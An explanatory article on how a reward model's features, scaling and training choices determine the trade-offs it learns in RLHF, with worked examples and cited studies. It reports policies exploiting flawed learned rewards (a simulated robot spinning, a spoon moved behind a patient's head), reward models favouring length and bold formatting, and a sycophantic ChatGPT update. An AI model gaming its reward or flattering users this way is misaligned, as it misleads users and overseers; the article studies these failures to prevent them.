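# How the features of a reward model shape the trade-offs it learns

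## How a reward model sets trade-offs

A reward model is a program that scores a response to a prompt with a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train the reward model to predict which response people prefer. They then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

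A reward model gives each response a single score, which has to reflect everything people care about in an answer. Some answers are accurate but cold and others are kind but vague, so any scoring rule determines how much of one good quality makes up for a lack of another. In RLHF, the model learns this trade-off by fitting people's choices, rather than having someone set it by hand. The trade-off depends partly on the model's features, which are the numbers it uses to represent a response before scoring it.

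Early learned reward functions used features that people had named. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studied how to recover a reward function from observed behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) applied the idea to highway driving, with a reward of the form $R = w \cdot \phi$. Here $\phi$ lists features that an engineer wrote down, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, and the weights $w$ represent how a driver trades them off. This approach requires someone to think of every relevant feature beforehand, which *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) calls impossible for most real-world tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the list with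 a neural network fitted to people's choices between short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) then built a reward model on top of the language model GPT-2. This work draws on inverse reinforcement learning, but *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that the RLHF literature hardly mentions the older field.

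### One prompt and two answers

Suppose a user feels terrible with a cold and asks whether antibiotics will help. An accurate but curt answer states only that colds are viral and that antibiotics do nothing against viruses. A warmer but less accurate answer opens with sympathy, recommends rest and fluids, and adds that antibiotics might help if the cold drags on.

A reward model starts with an encoder, a pretrained language model that reads the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ together and turns them into a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$. These numbers are the response's features, and the full list is its representation. Ziegler and colleagues' GPT-2 produced 1,280 features. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which keeps only the encoder's output at the last token of the response.

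The reward head $g$, a small final part of the model, turns the features into a score: $r(x,y) = g(\phi(x,y))$. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) replaced GPT-3's next-word prediction layer with one that outputs a single number. Most heads are linear, so the score is a weighted sum of the features. Some are nonlinear, such as the one in *OR Else* (2026), which is a small neural network with one hidden layer on top of a frozen Llama model's 2,048 features.

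Training then needs preference pairs: two responses to one prompt and a label for the one that an annotator preferred. Comparisons are easier to collect than grades. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and even on comparisons the team's own members, picking the best of four texts, agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model links such noisy choices to scores. It assumes that

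$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points is used to estimate who will win. For each pair, the training loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ is the other. The loss is 0.693 when the scores are equal and falls towards zero as the preferred response's lead grows.

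The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this along with the loss. Doubling every score, however, raises the 73% to 88%. The data therefore determine the scale of the reward but not its zero point.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sums up the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and for a linear head on fixed features a single training step shows where the exchange rate comes from:

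$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(1-p)\,\big[\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)\big].$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $p$ is the probability that the current weights give to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picks the curt answer about antibiotics, the step raises the weight of every feature on which the curt answer is higher and lowers the weight of every feature on which the warm one is higher. After thousands of pairs the weights reflect which differences tended to go with winning. They need not reflect why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if most preferred responses in a dataset have a polite tone, training may raise the weight of politeness everywhere, including on prompts where it has no bearing. (In ordinary training the encoder changes as well, so the features shift while the weights do.)

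The fit also has to average over people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) expresses its target as pooled preferences, the rates at which a group of annotators prefers one response to another. If 60 in 100 annotators prefer the warm answer, the best fit to that pair alone scores the warm answer $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4, higher than the other.

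In the last step, the policy writes answers to a new set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The policy gets no feedback from annotators at this stage, so it trains on whatever trade-offs the reward model has learned.

### Attributes and features

Attributes, such as warmth and accuracy, are properties of a response that an observer can name and judge. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, so it depends on the reader's impression. A feature is a coordinate inside the reward model, and features don't necessarily correspond to attributes. One attribute may be spread over hundreds of coordinates,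 share a coordinate with other attributes, or have no counterpart at all. For example, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a Bradley–Terry reward model has trouble learning whether an answer in mathematics is correct and relies instead on how detailed the solution looks.

Attributes can also occur together in the text that models learn from, though researchers dispute how closely warmth and error are linked. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models on real conversations with the responses rewritten to be warmer, and wrong answers rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. When they trained three of the models on responses rewritten in a cold style instead, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, used the unchanged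 responses as a control. Their Llama model lost nine points on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, whether the responses were unchanged or rewritten to be warmer. They attribute the loss to the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests. The unchanged responses are the better control for testing whether warmth itself causes errors, because cold rewriting also makes answers more direct and concise, which could help by itself. These experiments trained models directly on example responses, so they don't show how a reward model weighs warmth and accuracy.

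### The trade-off rate

To keep the arithmetic visible, take a reward model whose features happen to be accuracy $a$ and warmth $m$, each on a ten-point scale, with the linear reward

$$r = 0.5a + 0.4m.$$

Losing a point of accuracy lowers the reward by 0.5 and gaining a point of warmth raises it by 0.4, so 1.25 points of warmth make up for one point of accuracy. For a linear reward, this trade-off rate is the ratio of the two weights, $w_a/w_m$. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) defines the same ratio as the "tradeoff point".

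Their example is an assistant that books a flight for its owner. The choices are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours and $9 for one hour. If the reward penalizes an hour as much as $9, the assistant books the one-hour flight. If it penalizes a dollar as much as nine hours, the assistant books the cheapest. As the penalty for an hour rises, the choice switches to the five-hour flight at 25 cents, the two-hour flight at about $1.33 and the one-hour flight at $3. Changing the rate between these points has no effect, and neither does raising it further above $3, so the assistant books the same flight whether an hour counts as much as $4 or $9. How much a trade-off rate matters therefore depends on the available options, and two rewards that had always led to the same choice could lead to different choices with a new set of flights.

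A curved reward has no single rate. The rate at a given response is the ratio of two partial derivatives,

$$\frac{\partial r/\partial a}{\partial r/\partial m},$$

that is, how fast the score rises with accuracy there, divided by how fast it rises with warmth. Take $r = 0.5a + 2\sqrt{m}$, in which each further point of warmth earns less than the one before. The rate works out at $0.5\sqrt{m}$. For a response with a warmth of 2, about 0.7 points of warmth offset a lost point of accuracy; at a warmth of 8 it takes 1.4. These are rates for small changes. To compare two quite different answers one has to compute both scores.

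A linear head does not make the reward linear in attributes, because the encoder sits in between. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial a} = \sum_k \frac{\partial g}{\partial \phi_k}\,\frac{\partial \phi_k}{\partial a}.$$

The left factor in each term belongs to the head and the right one to the encoder. Even with constant weights, the trade-off rate can differ between a medical question and a request for a poem if the encoder registers accuracy more strongly in one than in the other. (Text does not vary smoothly, so in practice the derivative stands for the effect of a small edit.)

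### Decisive attributes

To apply the linear reward to the two answers about antibiotics, we can score the curt one 9 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and the warm one 5 for accuracy and 8 for warmth.

| | From accuracy | From warmth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt answer | 4.5 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| Warm answer | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Warm answer's lead | −2.0 | +2.4 | +0.4 |

The warm answer wins by 0.4. An attribute is decisive for a pair if removing its contribution would reverse the ranking. Warmth is decisive here because without it the curt answer would win by 2.0. Accuracy is not, because removing it would only increase the warm answer's lead. Accuracy has the larger weight, so a reader who looked at the weights alone would have guessed that the curt answer wins. The warm answer wins because the answers differ by six points on warmth and only four on accuracy.

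With more attributes, several may be decisive. It is also possible that none is, for example when two attributes each favour the winner strongly enough that it would win without the other.

A small change in a weight can change which answer wins. If the warmth weight drops from 0.4 to 0.3, the curt answer wins, 5.1 to 4.9, because accuracy is now decisive. Adding an extra signal worth 0.1 per point of warmth is enough to reverse that result. This resembles what OpenAI described in May 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

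### What it means for a trade-off to depend on the representation

The phrase covers three different situations, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A reward's coefficients can change without changing how it ranks responses. If we replace warmth $m$ with a feature $s = a + m$, the same reward becomes $r = 0.1a + 0.4s$. The curt answer still scores 5.3 and the warm one 5.7. The ratio of the weights drops from 1.25 to 0.25, but accuracy counts as much as before because a point of accuracy now also raises $s$. This is a recoding, a new description of the same responses that loses no information, and the next section proves when it is harmless. As long as every score stays the same, there is no reason to expect a policy trained on the reward to behave differently.

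Features change a reward model's behaviour when they rule out some rankings. A reward of the form $g(\phi(x,y))$ must give the same score to any two responses with the same features. In an example from Dong and colleagues, two yes-or-no features describe each response, and annotators prefer a (1,1) response to a (1,0) response two times in three. A reward model that encodes only the first feature cannot tell these responses apart, so it predicts even odds however long it trains. Suppose an encoder gave the curt answer about antibiotics the same features as an equally curt answer claiming that antibiotics cure colds. Accuracy would then add nothing to the reward in that comparison, and even the slightest extra warmth would make up for losing it. A more powerful head does not help. Bobu and colleagues stress that the choice of features limits which rewards a system can learn, whether the function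 on top is a linear sum or a neural network.

A simple head also limits the trade-offs a reward model can learn. With accuracy and warmth as features, a linear head cannot reward warmth only when the answer is right, because each point of warmth adds the same amount to the score whether the answer is right or wrong.

Behaviour also changes when training learns a different reward from the same data. Imagine that in every preference pair the preferred answer is one point more accurate and one point warmer. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. Accuracy and warmth weights of 0.9 and 0, 0.5 and 0.4, or 0 and 0.9 all predict the labels equally well. But on the antibiotics pair, where the curt answer is more accurate and less warm, these weights put the curt answer ahead by 3.6, behind by 0.4 and behind by 5.4, respectively. Something other than the data must determine which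 weights training learns, and one candidate is how the reward model encodes responses.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model trained from the same six language models, with the same preference data and the same loss. One kind applies a linear head to the language model's internal features. The other computes the reward from how probable the language model makes the response, relative to how probable it was before this training. The probability-based models relied more on the particular words in a response. They usually ranked responses less accurately than the linear-head models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, but did as well or better when the subject switched to mathematics or code. The experiment measured how often each model ranked pairs correctly, but did not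 measure trade-off rates. It also kept the starting features the same and varied only how the reward was computed from the language model. The results are therefore good evidence that preference data alone do not determine which reward a model learns, but only indirect evidence about how much changing the features would change the trade-off rate between two attributes such as warmth and accuracy.

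## When recoding the features changes what is learned

Replacing warmth $m$ with the sum of accuracy and warmth, $s = a + m$, changes a reward model's weights but, as the antibiotics answers showed, none of its scores. The same is true of any linear recoding that loses no information, provided the weights change to match. Write the features as a vector $\phi$ and let the new features be $\phi' = A\phi$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. With new weights $w' = A^{-\top}w$ (the transposed inverse of $A$, applied to the old weights),

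$$w' \cdot \phi' = w^\top A^{-1} A \phi = w \cdot \phi.$$

It is a mistake to compare raw weights across reward models with different features. If $s = a + m$, then $2a + m$ and $a + s$ are the same reward, but the weights are 2:1 in the first and 1:1 in the second. The trade-off rate between $a$ and $m$ is 2 in both, because it depends on how the score responds to the attributes themselves.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability, which they regard as superficial, arises when rewards differ only in their units. For example, an agent that gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states will behave exactly like one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Experimental unidentifiability is more serious because the rewards really are different, but the observed behaviour is too narrow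 to tell them apart. Recoding the features of a finished reward model, with its weights adjusted to match, is as harmless as a change of units. But recoding the features before training can affect which of several experimentally unidentified rewards the model learns.

### The same preferences, two different rewards

Suppose that in every pair in a dataset, one response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and annotators choose it 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 88% corresponds to a score difference of 2. As with accuracy and warmth earlier, the data determine only the sum of the two weights, $w_a + w_\ell = 2$.

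Training is usually biased towards small weights. Developers often add a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and as that penalty shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the perfect fit with the smallest norm, which is (1, 1). Plain gradient descent reaches the same solution without a penalty if it starts from zero. Each step adds a multiple of the feature difference, which is always (1, 1), so the two weights stay equal until they add up to 2.

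Encoding length on a scale three times larger changes the feature difference in every pair to (1, 3). The smallest weights that produce a score difference of 2 are then 0.2 for accuracy and 0.6 for the rescaled length feature. One original unit of length is three units of the new feature, so in the original units the weights are 0.2 and 1.8. Training favors the larger feature because it can produce the same score with a smaller weight. Each step of gradient descent moves the length weight three times as far as the accuracy weight, and each unit of that weight counts three times as much, so length ends up with nine times the weight of accuracy in the original units.

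The two reward models agree on every training pair but disagree on a new pair in which response A is more accurate by 1 and response B is longer by 0.5. With the original encoding, A leads by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. With length stretched, B leads by $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. In general, multiplying the length feature by $c$ makes a unit of accuracy worth $1/c^2$ units of length, so even a modest change of scale can change the trade-off a lot.

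Mixing features can also change the learned trade-off. Suppose we leave the scale alone and use accuracy and the sum of accuracy and length as the two features, as in the harmless example above. Converted back to the original features, the smallest-norm solution has a weight of 1.2 on accuracy and 0.8 on length, so the trade-off rate goes from 1 to 1.5.

Some recodings, such as rotations, are still harmless. A penalty on the new weights is the same as penalizing $w^\top (A^\top A)^{-1} w$ in the old ones, which is the old penalty if $A$ is a rotation. Recodings that stretch the features or mix them in other ways change the penalty. Recoding the penalty along with the features would recover the original reward, but that requires deciding which set of features counts as the original.

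### What preference data can identify

Under the Bradley–Terry model with a linear head, the predicted probability for a pair depends on the weights only through $w \cdot \delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two responses' features. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every $\delta$ in a dataset, we can add any multiple of $u$ to the weights without changing any prediction on that dataset. In the accuracy-and-length dataset, every $\delta$ is a multiple of (1, 1), so the data don't constrain the weights along (1, −1). Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, prove that for linear models, unlimited comparisons identify the weights if and only if the feature differences span the feature space.

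Comparisons carry information about a feature's weight only if the feature differs between the two responses in a pair. If every comparison matches two responses of equal length, the dataset carries no information about the weight on length, even if it contains both very short and very long responses. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel for the same reason. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the comparison carries no information about the first weight.

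The number of features also affects how much data is needed. A linear head on 2,048 features needs at least 2,048 pairs with linearly independent differences to determine every weight. Similarly, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) report in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward is easier to identify from demonstrations when the set of features is smaller.

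Disagreement among annotators helps identify the weights. The example fixed the sum of the weights at 2 because the annotators agreed 88% of the time. Had they agreed every time, we would know only that the sum was positive. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) study the usual assumption that people choose between short stretches of an agent's behaviour by comparing total reward. They prove that, under this assumption, even infinitely many noiseless preferences may fail to identify a reward with the right optimal policies. Making the reward model more flexible can also create new ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a spread as well as an average reward, and proves that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify both. Adding labels for whether individual responses clear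 two different quality thresholds makes both identifiable.

How much this matters depends on how people use the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) argues that ambiguity is harmless when every reward compatible with the data leads to the same outcome. If a policy could choose only between responses like those in the training pairs, weights of (1, 1) and (0.2, 1.8) would be interchangeable. They stop being interchangeable once the policy can write a longer answer without making it more accurate, because they reward the added length differently.

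### How training chooses among rewards that fit

Weight penalties are the best-understood reason that recoding features changes what a model learns. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) point out that penalized models are often sensitive to the scale of their features, so statisticians routinely normalize features before fitting. They show that the choice of normalization also changes the fitted coefficients. For yes-or-no features, even the proportion of yeses affects the result. The trade-off a penalized reward model learns therefore depends on how its features are scaled, even after normalization.

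Early stopping favours large features even when the data determine every weight. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the standard result that, with a squared-error loss, the remaining error along each direction shrinks as $e^{-\eta \lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the features vary along that direction. Suppose accuracy and length vary independently and by equal amounts, and we again stretch length by a factor of three, which makes its $\lambda$ nine times larger. When the accuracy weight has moved 10% of the way to its correct value, the length weight has moved 61%. With enough training, both weights reach their correct values and the scale stops mattering, but a reward model that stopped early would give length too much weight relative to accuracy.

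When the preferences are perfectly consistent, there is no finite best fit, because larger weights always lower the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the weights in unpenalized logistic regression still converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution, which separates the data with the widest gap relative to the size of the weights. This direction also depends on how the features are scaled. In our example, it gives equal weights with the original encoding and a ratio of 1 to 9 with length stretched, just as before. Convergence is very slow, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes late training as a long period in which the weights grow while their direction slowly rotates. A reward model trained for a single pass over its data may stop well short of the maximum-margin direction.

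The starting weights also affect the learned trade-off. Gradient descent moves the weights only along feature differences that occur in the data, so they keep their initial values in every other direction. With the original encoding and a start at (0.5, −0.5), training ends at (1.5, 0.5), where one unit of accuracy raises the reward as much as three units of length. This matters in fine-tuning because most of a language reward model's parameters start from pretrained values, and where the preference data don't change them, pretraining largely determines the behaviour.

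The choice of optimizer also affects what is learned. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. In the stretched example, this cancels the larger gradient on length, so both weights start at zero and move in equal steps until they reach 0.5. In the original units, the weights are 0.5 for accuracy and 1.5 for length. Response B still wins the new pair, but by only 0.25. Adam reduces the effect of scale from a factor of nine to a factor of three. However, it treats each coordinate separately, so even a rotation of the features can change what it learns.

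### From linear models to large networks

The results so far are proofs or exact calculations about linear heads on fixed features, but ordinary training also changes the encoder. Zhu and colleagues note that they hold the features fixed for simplicity, even though InstructGPT's could change. In theory, linear results can also apply when the whole network is trained, because an infinitely wide network, suitably set up, behaves throughout training like a linear model with a very large, fixed set of features. But large language models are finite, and it is unclear how closely they follow this theory when fine-tuned on preferences.

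Experiments on smaller networks suggest that the linear theory may understate the problem. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. Their classification task had a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that matched it less often but was amplified. In one set of runs, the shortcut matched the label 85% of the time and was 64 times larger than the core feature. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, while linear models were relatively unbiased.

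Scale had a much larger effect on the linear model in the accuracy-and-length example because the data were different. Hermann and colleagues' two features often disagreed, so the data identified both weights and a linear model could recover them. Nonlinear networks were sensitive to scale even with these data. Hermann and colleagues also prove that, in two-layer networks, the bias is absent without a nonlinearity and present with ReLU, one of the most common nonlinearities. The proof relies on approximations, including the assumption that examples within each class vary little.

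Lim and colleagues consider that assumption risky, since real data are more scattered. They find that without it, even linear networks give more influence to whatever feature dominates the majority of examples. They report the same pattern in small nonlinear networks and in ResNet-18, an image classifier. In one of their image datasets, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water, and the features the network learns fastest respond to the background.

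Extending this to language models also requires a way to measure how "large" a feature is. In a linear model, a feature's availability depends on its scale. For neural networks, *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing ideas about what makes a feature easy to learn, including how few parameters it takes and how easily a simple probe can read it off the network before training. Reward models probably favour features that are available in some such sense, but nobody can yet calculate a large reward model's trade-off rates from its base model's features.

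### Causal confusion in simulated robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was an early systematic study of this problem in reward learning. The researchers used simulated robots whose true reward they knew, so they could label preferences automatically and check the results. To get a mix of good and bad behaviour, they added varying amounts of random action to an expert policy. They labelled every pair of behaviours using the true reward, and their largest dataset had 52,326 pairs. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, to learn a reward from these pairs, using Adam, weight decay and early stopping. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

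| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (touch a target) | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards ranked unseen pairs well, but policies trained on them did badly. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one, which suggests that the problem was the reward and not the reinforcement learning. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4.

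Tien and colleagues found that the Reacher robot folded its arm and spun very fast because the learned reward gave angular velocity a slight positive weight. Angular velocity has no bearing on the true reward, but the two were slightly correlated in the training data. Velocity can take very large values, so spinning fast enough turned that small weight into a high score. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in almost every example, so the signed distance to the mouth carried nearly the same information as the absolute distance. The reward network learned the signed version, which turns negative behind the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

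The experiment that came closest to testing representation removed "distractor" features, which have no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, this drastically improved performance with the same preferences, and performance fell almost linearly as distractors were added back. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature did affect the true reward.

This is good evidence that a reward model can fit preferences almost perfectly and still get the trade-offs badly wrong, and that the choice of input features can determine whether it does. It is weaker evidence about scale. Tien and colleagues did not vary a feature's scale alone, and velocity's wide range mattered partly because the policy could exploit it later. The networks were also tiny by current standards.

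### Length and formatting

In language data, the obvious correlated cues are length and formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that preferred responses were longer on average in all four preference datasets they examined. In one set of real conversations judged by users, preferred responses averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for rejected ones. Longer answers may often be better, so a reward model trained on such pairs must estimate how much of the preference was for length itself.

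To test the effect of formatting alone, Zhang and colleagues took responses containing a pattern such as bold text, made copies without it, and checked which version each reward model scored higher. An unbiased model would favour the formatted version about half the time. One widely used Bradley–Terry model favoured bold text in 95.5% of pairs and lists in 68.5%. They then deleted every example containing these patterns from a training set and trained a reward model on the rest. This model favoured bold text in 57.5% of pairs and lists in 51%. Zhang and colleagues call the 57.5% a significant bias, though with 200 test pairs it is only about two standard errors from 50%.

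They also added biased pairs, in which the preferred response had the pattern and the other was the same response without it. Adding bold pairs equal to 0.7% of the dataset's size, at most about 500 pairs, raised the preference for bold text to 88%, and the same proportion of list pairs raised the preference for lists to 77.5%. We would expect this from the linear theory. After the filtering, the data did not constrain the formatting direction, so a few hundred examples were enough to set its weight, since none of the other tens of thousands of pairs counteracted them.

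Correlated features can get misleading weights even when the data identify every weight. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a hidden variable that raises both the quality and the length of a response. Length has no effect on preference in the simulation, but ordinary regression on estimated quality and length gives length a weight of about 0.53. More of the same data would only make that estimate more precise. A correction that first removes whatever length can predict brings the weight to roughly zero, but it requires knowing beforehand that length should not count.

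Other recent methods depend on similar outside knowledge. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the representation into factors that should affect the reward and factors, such as length and style, that should not. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compares rewrites that differ in length but not in content, and reports that its reward models favor neither the longer nor the shorter version. In both cases, developers supply a judgement, missing from the preference pairs, about which differences matter.

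### Would more varied data solve the problem?

In principle, we could fix the accuracy-and-length dataset by adding pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter. The data would then identify both weights, and the encoding would stop mattering. Amin and Singh show that a learner who can choose the environments in which it observes an agent can eliminate experimental unidentifiability, often with few experiments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that behaviour in sufficiently different environments identifies a reward up to a constant, assuming the agent's choices are somewhat random. Tien and colleagues also found a case where more data helped. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward learned from 780 pairs was wrong, but the reward learned from 52,326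 pairs ranked the expert policy first.

We can use an example to see how many separating pairs are needed. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, so the true weights are 2 for accuracy and 0 for length. We have 10,000 pairs, and in all but a few, the more accurate response is also longer by the same amount. To get exact answers, we can fit the score differences by squared error and add a penalty of 200 times the sum of the squared weights. The table gives the learned weights for accuracy and length in the original units.

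| Pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter | Original encoding | Length stretched threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.20 and 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.08 and 0.90 | 0.47 and 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.49 and 0.49 | 1.35 and 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1.90 and 0.08 | 1.90 and 0.08 |

With 1,000 separating pairs, the encoding makes no difference to two decimal places. With 10, the feature differences already span the space and the weights are formally identifiable, but the learned reward is still badly wrong and depends heavily on the encoding. Checking whether the data span the feature space is therefore not enough. Rolland and colleagues give a related warning that their own identifiability test can mislead when applied to estimated quantities, because small errors can change the result.

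The table also assumes that the loss is summed over all pairs, so the penalty has less influence as the dataset grows. If training averages the loss and keeps the penalty fixed, as is common, only the proportion of separating pairs matters. Ten times as much data with the same mix would then give the same weights.

Even without a penalty, directions along which the training pairs vary little are hard to learn. Zhu and colleagues bound the error in the weights using a measure that counts errors less in directions where the pairs vary less, so the bound allows large errors in those directions. By their formula, a direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many pairs for the same precision. They also construct a problem with four responses in which picking the response with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons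 there are. Marking down responses that the data cover poorly makes the loss shrink as comparisons accumulate.

Most real datasets grow by adding more of the same kind of pair. In Tien and colleagues' Reacher task, increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate only from 4% to 10%. Even a deliberate correction may cover only the directions its designers had in mind. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the Bradley–Terry model above that other researchers had retrained to remove several known biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

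The annotators may also use only some of the variation in the dataset. Bower and Balzano suggest that when two items differ strikingly in a few respects, people judge by those and ignore the rest. If so, a pair in which one response is slightly more accurate and the other is three times as long may carry no information about accuracy, because the annotators ignored it. In Bower and Balzano's model, the differences people attend to have to span the feature space.

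Choosing the pairs that would help most is better than collecting pairs at random. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking annotators about pairs whose feature difference $\delta$ is poorly covered by the existing data, as measured by $\delta^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \delta$, where $\Sigma$ summarizes the feature differences seen so far. Without the $\lambda I$ term, this measure would be the same under any invertible linear recoding. But the term is necessary exactly when the data leave some direction completely uncovered, and it depends on the scale of the features. The encoding therefore affects which pairs are chosen at the start, when the gaps are largest.

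## Features that are missing, merged or too fine

Adding pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter separates accuracy from length only if the reward model has features for both. If annotators care about an attribute that the reward model has no feature for, no number of pairs will give that attribute a weight. The remaining features take on part of its weight, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

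### How a missing feature distorts the other weights

Suppose annotators judge responses by helpfulness $h$ and caution $c$, with a true reward of $r = h + 2c$, and the reward model has a feature for helpfulness only. Write $\Delta h$, $\Delta c$ and $\Delta r$ for the differences between the two responses in a pair. If we fit the reward differences by least squares, the weight on helpfulness is

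$$w = \frac{E[\Delta h\,\Delta r]}{E[\Delta h^2]} = 1 + 2\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \frac{E[\Delta h\,\Delta c]}{E[\Delta h^2]}.$$

The slope $\gamma$ is the average change in caution for each unit of helpfulness. If more helpful answers tend to contain fewer warnings, so that caution falls by 0.4 per unit of helpfulness, the learned weight on helpfulness is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. If caution falls by 0.6, the weight is $-0.2$, and the reward model penalizes helpfulness even though every annotator values it.

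The learned weight of 0.2 on helpfulness is correct as a prediction about responses like the training ones, where an answer that is one point more helpful is worth only 0.2 more on average. But it distorts the trade-offs between helpfulness and other features. Suppose annotators also value warmth, with a true weight of 1, and warmth is unrelated to both helpfulness and caution. The reward model learns 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for warmth, so an extra 0.2 points of warmth makes up for a lost point of helpfulness, whereas annotators would want a full point.

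In a Bradley–Terry fit, however, an unseen attribute shrinks the weights of the visible features even when it is uncorrelated with those features. Suppose one response in each pair is more helpful by 1, and is equally likely to be more or less cautious by 1. Annotators choose the more helpful response 95% of the time when it is more cautious and 27% of the time when it is less cautious. Without caution as a feature, the model fits the average, 61%, and gives helpfulness a weight of 0.45 instead of 1. If caution is unrelated to all the visible features, their weights shrink by roughly the same factor, so the trade-off rates between them change little.

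More data does not remove the bias. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proves a bound for a related case, in which an agent's features contain some error because it computes them from an estimate of its environment's state. As the number of comparisons grows, one term in the bound shrinks, but another, proportional to the error in the estimated state, stays the same.

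Bobu and colleagues describe a person pushing a robot arm to keep a cup of liquid away from a laptop. If the robot has no feature for distance from the laptop, the push can change only the weights of its other features, and the robot may learn a preference the person never had.

### When a policy breaks the correlation

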